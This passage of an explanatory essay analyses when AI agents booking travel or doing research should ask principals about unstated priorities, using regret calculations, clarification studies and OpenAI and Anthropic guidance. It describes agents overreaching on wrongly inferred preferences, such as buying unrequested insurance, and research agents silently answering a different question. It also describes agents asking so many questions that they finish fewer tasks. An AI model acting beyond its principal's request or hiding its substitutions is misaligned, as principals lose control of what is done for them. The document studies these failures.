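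Asking is best when both mistakes have an expected cost above 5. If R is the regret from wrongly ignoring a priority, W the regret from needlessly honouring it and c the cost of asking, the agent should ask when the probability p satisfies

c/R < p < 1 − c/W

This range runs from 5% to 92% for the refundable ticket but only from 50% to 67% for the aisle seat, so an agent can be very unsure about the seat and still have no good reason to ask.

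The agent can get a probability somewhat wrong without doing much harm. If 80% of the people who care about arriving in time would have said so, silence lowers the probability that the principal cares to 0.64. Honouring the priority then has an expected loss of 7.2 points, so the agent should ask, but going ahead anyway would lose only 2.2 points more than asking. The loss from asking can matter more. If the principal is asleep and the fare will rise by 40 points before morning, asking loses 45 points, so the agent should buy the refundable ticket instead.

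Sometimes a third option avoids the choice. Suppose another fare is slightly more expensive than the cheapest and gives a credit for a later trip if the principal cancels. Its regret is 4 points if the principal wanted a full refund and 3 if they wanted the lowest price. The expected regret is 3.5, which is less than the penalty for asking. It can't exceed 4, so the agent doesn't need to know how likely the principal is to want a refund. CLIPS made a similar choice by expected cost when it opened the door that led to both likely gems.

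The calculation assumes that the principal knows the answer and will give it. It also takes the regrets as given, but an agent would have to estimate them too.

### Learning which questions to ask

The gain from a question has a standard definition in decision theory, where it is called the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use it in this form:

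value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

For the refundable ticket, this is 30 points before subtracting the burden of asking. The value depends on what the principal wants the result for. In one of their examples, someone requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

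M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions about pictures. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

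Training taught the assistant to ask about missing details but did not make it better at guessing them. When it could ask one question for each missing detail, training raised the share of missing details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask nothing, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards.

The trained assistant had not learned when to stop asking questions. In another test, it decided whether to ask again, and could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details. The trained models stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details, depending on the setting. This isn't surprising, because training had fixed the number of questions and rewarded only the details recovered, so the assistant had never practised deciding whether another question was worth asking.

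The researchers also tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
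| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions, though the gains on this scale are small. They also had to read and write more, since each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. A flat penalty of 5 points per question wouldn't reflect the extra reading and writing, which relevance theory would count as processing effort.

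The participants could see the photograph throughout, so there was always a right answer. M R and colleagues point out that people who delegate a task may have preferences that are still changing, may tolerate some variation, and may want the assistant to make some decisions.

### Preferences that a question cannot reach

*AcCoRD* includes changing and flexible preferences in its 100 shopping and 100 travel tasks. A language model plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of preference. The table gives the average scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the agent fully satisfied the preference.

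| Kind of preference | What the simulated user does | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | Reveals it when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Admits to being flexible once the agent reports difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | Accepts a fallback once the agent says the first choice is unavailable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed during the task | Mentions it only after the agent brings up the feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

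The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent that fails to satisfy one still gets some credit. This matches the regret calculation. If a principal would only slightly mind a middle seat, ignoring the preference does little harm, so the agent has less reason to ask.

In shopping, preferences that form during the task were the hardest for every model, though the test set contains only about 35 of them. The simulated user deflects general questions about whether anything else matters. In travel, three of the five models did worse on impossible preferences than on newly formed ones. An agent had only about 14 options for each booking, and only one met every preference, so the agent could satisfy a preference it had never uncovered by getting the others right. It could hardly do this in shopping, where it had more than a million products to choose from.

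The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent state, before each step, whether it was unsure about anything it should ask the user. On travel tasks, this raised the average number of messages Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent from 4.5 to 7.5, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked so many questions that it finished only 57% of the travel tasks, down from 100%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better when to ask.

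Better interpretation wouldn't reveal preferences that haven't formed yet, because a hearer can infer a preference from someone's words only if the preference influenced those words. Suppose 30% of travellers would want checked luggage once they saw a fare that included it, but no traveller has thought about luggage yet. Those 30% word their requests the same way as everyone else, so the request leaves the probability at 30%. The agent may be able to make a better estimate if it knows that the principal is going for two weeks or has paid for checked luggage on similar trips. It would then be predicting what the principal will come to want, and the principal could still decide otherwise.

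A question asked too early adds 5 points of regret and prevents none. If the principal had no view yet about refunds, asking in the abstract and then choosing the refundable ticket would bring the regret to 5 + 30 = 35, which is worse than choosing it without asking. Showing the principal the two fares side by side, with what happens to each if the meeting moves, might add 8 points for their time and let them form a preference. The agent then has to be careful about what it shows, because, as *Constructive Alignment* warns, it is helping to produce the preference.

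### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies' published guidelines for how their models should behave now deal directly with unstated priorities. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's guidelines, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. The Model Spec is now organised around five values, and the first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of the approach.

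*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the updated spec that warns against two opposite mistakes. If a model follows instructions only literally, it fails in cases its users did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or time to reflect, and may raise these considerations. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

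The luggage example falls under this rule. An agent that predicts its principal will want a checked bag should show the fare that includes one, but should not buy it based on the prediction alone.

According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec also tells the model to cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, like choosing the fare that suits either kind of principal. The model should check with users when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not generalise too far from this history or let it override the details of a request. For example, if a principal has always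 taken an aisle seat and now asks for a window seat, the model should choose the window seat.

One background priority is that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. This used to be a rule that users could not override, and it is now a default that they can. The change may make little practical difference, but Mowshowitz regrets it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. They ask Claude to attend to unstated standards and to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For the Lisbon request, booking a flight that lands after the meeting would be too literal, and rescheduling the meeting to catch a cheaper flight would be too liberal. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's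 set of principles and rules of action.

The companies' guidance gives general direction and rules out the crudest mistakes, but it sets no threshold for asking. A model must judge whether a 50% chance that the user wants a refund justifies an interruption. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. A model may also fail to follow the guidance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and is testing new ways to train them to follow it.

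### Acting on a priority the principal never had

An agent *overreaches* when it acts on a priority that it has wrongly attributed to its principal. Under the regret calculation, an agent should risk some overreach to avoid worse mistakes. An agent that can't ask should choose a flight that arrives before the meeting as long as the probability that the principal cares is above 20/220, or about 9%. An agent acting at that threshold would overreach about nine times out of ten.

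Small mistakes also add up. Suppose an agent makes ten separate inferences, each 89% likely to be right, and a mistake in any of them would do as little harm as a wrong arrival time. Acting on all ten has an expected loss of 22 points, compared with 50 for asking about each, so the agent should act. But there is a 69% chance that at least one is wrong, so the principal will usually find something in the booking that they didn't want.

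An agent that imagines unlikely disasters can lose many points by guarding against each one. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that the principal needs some form of travel insurance and would lose 2,000 points without it, while a needless policy wastes 4. The expected loss is 20 points if the agent ignores the risk, 5 if it asks, and 3.96 if it buys the policy, so it buys the policy. Twenty such extras would lose about 79 points, even though the agent could justify each one. It could ask a single question about all twenty, but it will miss that option if it considers them one at a time.

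Under relevance theory, the agent alone is responsible for buying the insurance, because nothing in the request conveyed a wish for it. The calculation leaves this out, but a designer could include it by penalizing the agent for spending money without being asked. An extra 2 points for each needless policy would raise the expected penalty for buying to 5.94, and the agent would ask first.

Research agents already fill gaps in a query with their own assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* based its incomplete queries on the conversations of three junior researchers, who often left out the scope of a question, its technical terms or their preferences. The table shows results from one of its three benchmarks for queries with all of these details removed. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a report answered the complete question.

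| Agent | Score, complete query | Score, incomplete query | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

In one case, the complete query was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the query omitted the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu-8B wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. On the two benchmarks where the researchers checked citations, the agents' sources supported their claims about as often with incomplete queries as with complete ones. A user could therefore check every reference and still not notice that the report answered a different question.

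When the scope was missing, the agents probably relied more on what they had learned in training to fill in a substitute, since more of the words in their searches came from neither the user's query nor the documents they had found. An agent that does this when booking a flight may choose what a typical traveller wants, which is a reasonable prior but a poor guide to an unusual principal.

The study provides less evidence on whether asking would have helped. The agents had no instructions about incomplete queries, and nobody was there to answer the few questions they asked. In three of the four conditions, scores fell further when an agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice that anything was missing, perhaps because agents noticed the gap mainly in the hardest cases.

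Stating an assumption is more useful before an agent acts than after. The principal can quickly read "I'm about to book the 9:15, which lands two hours before your meeting" and doesn't need to reply if they agree. If they plan to join the meeting by phone, they can object before the agent spends the money. Proceeding unless the principal objects works for a flight that stays on sale for an hour, but not for uploading a passport scan, which the agent can't undo.
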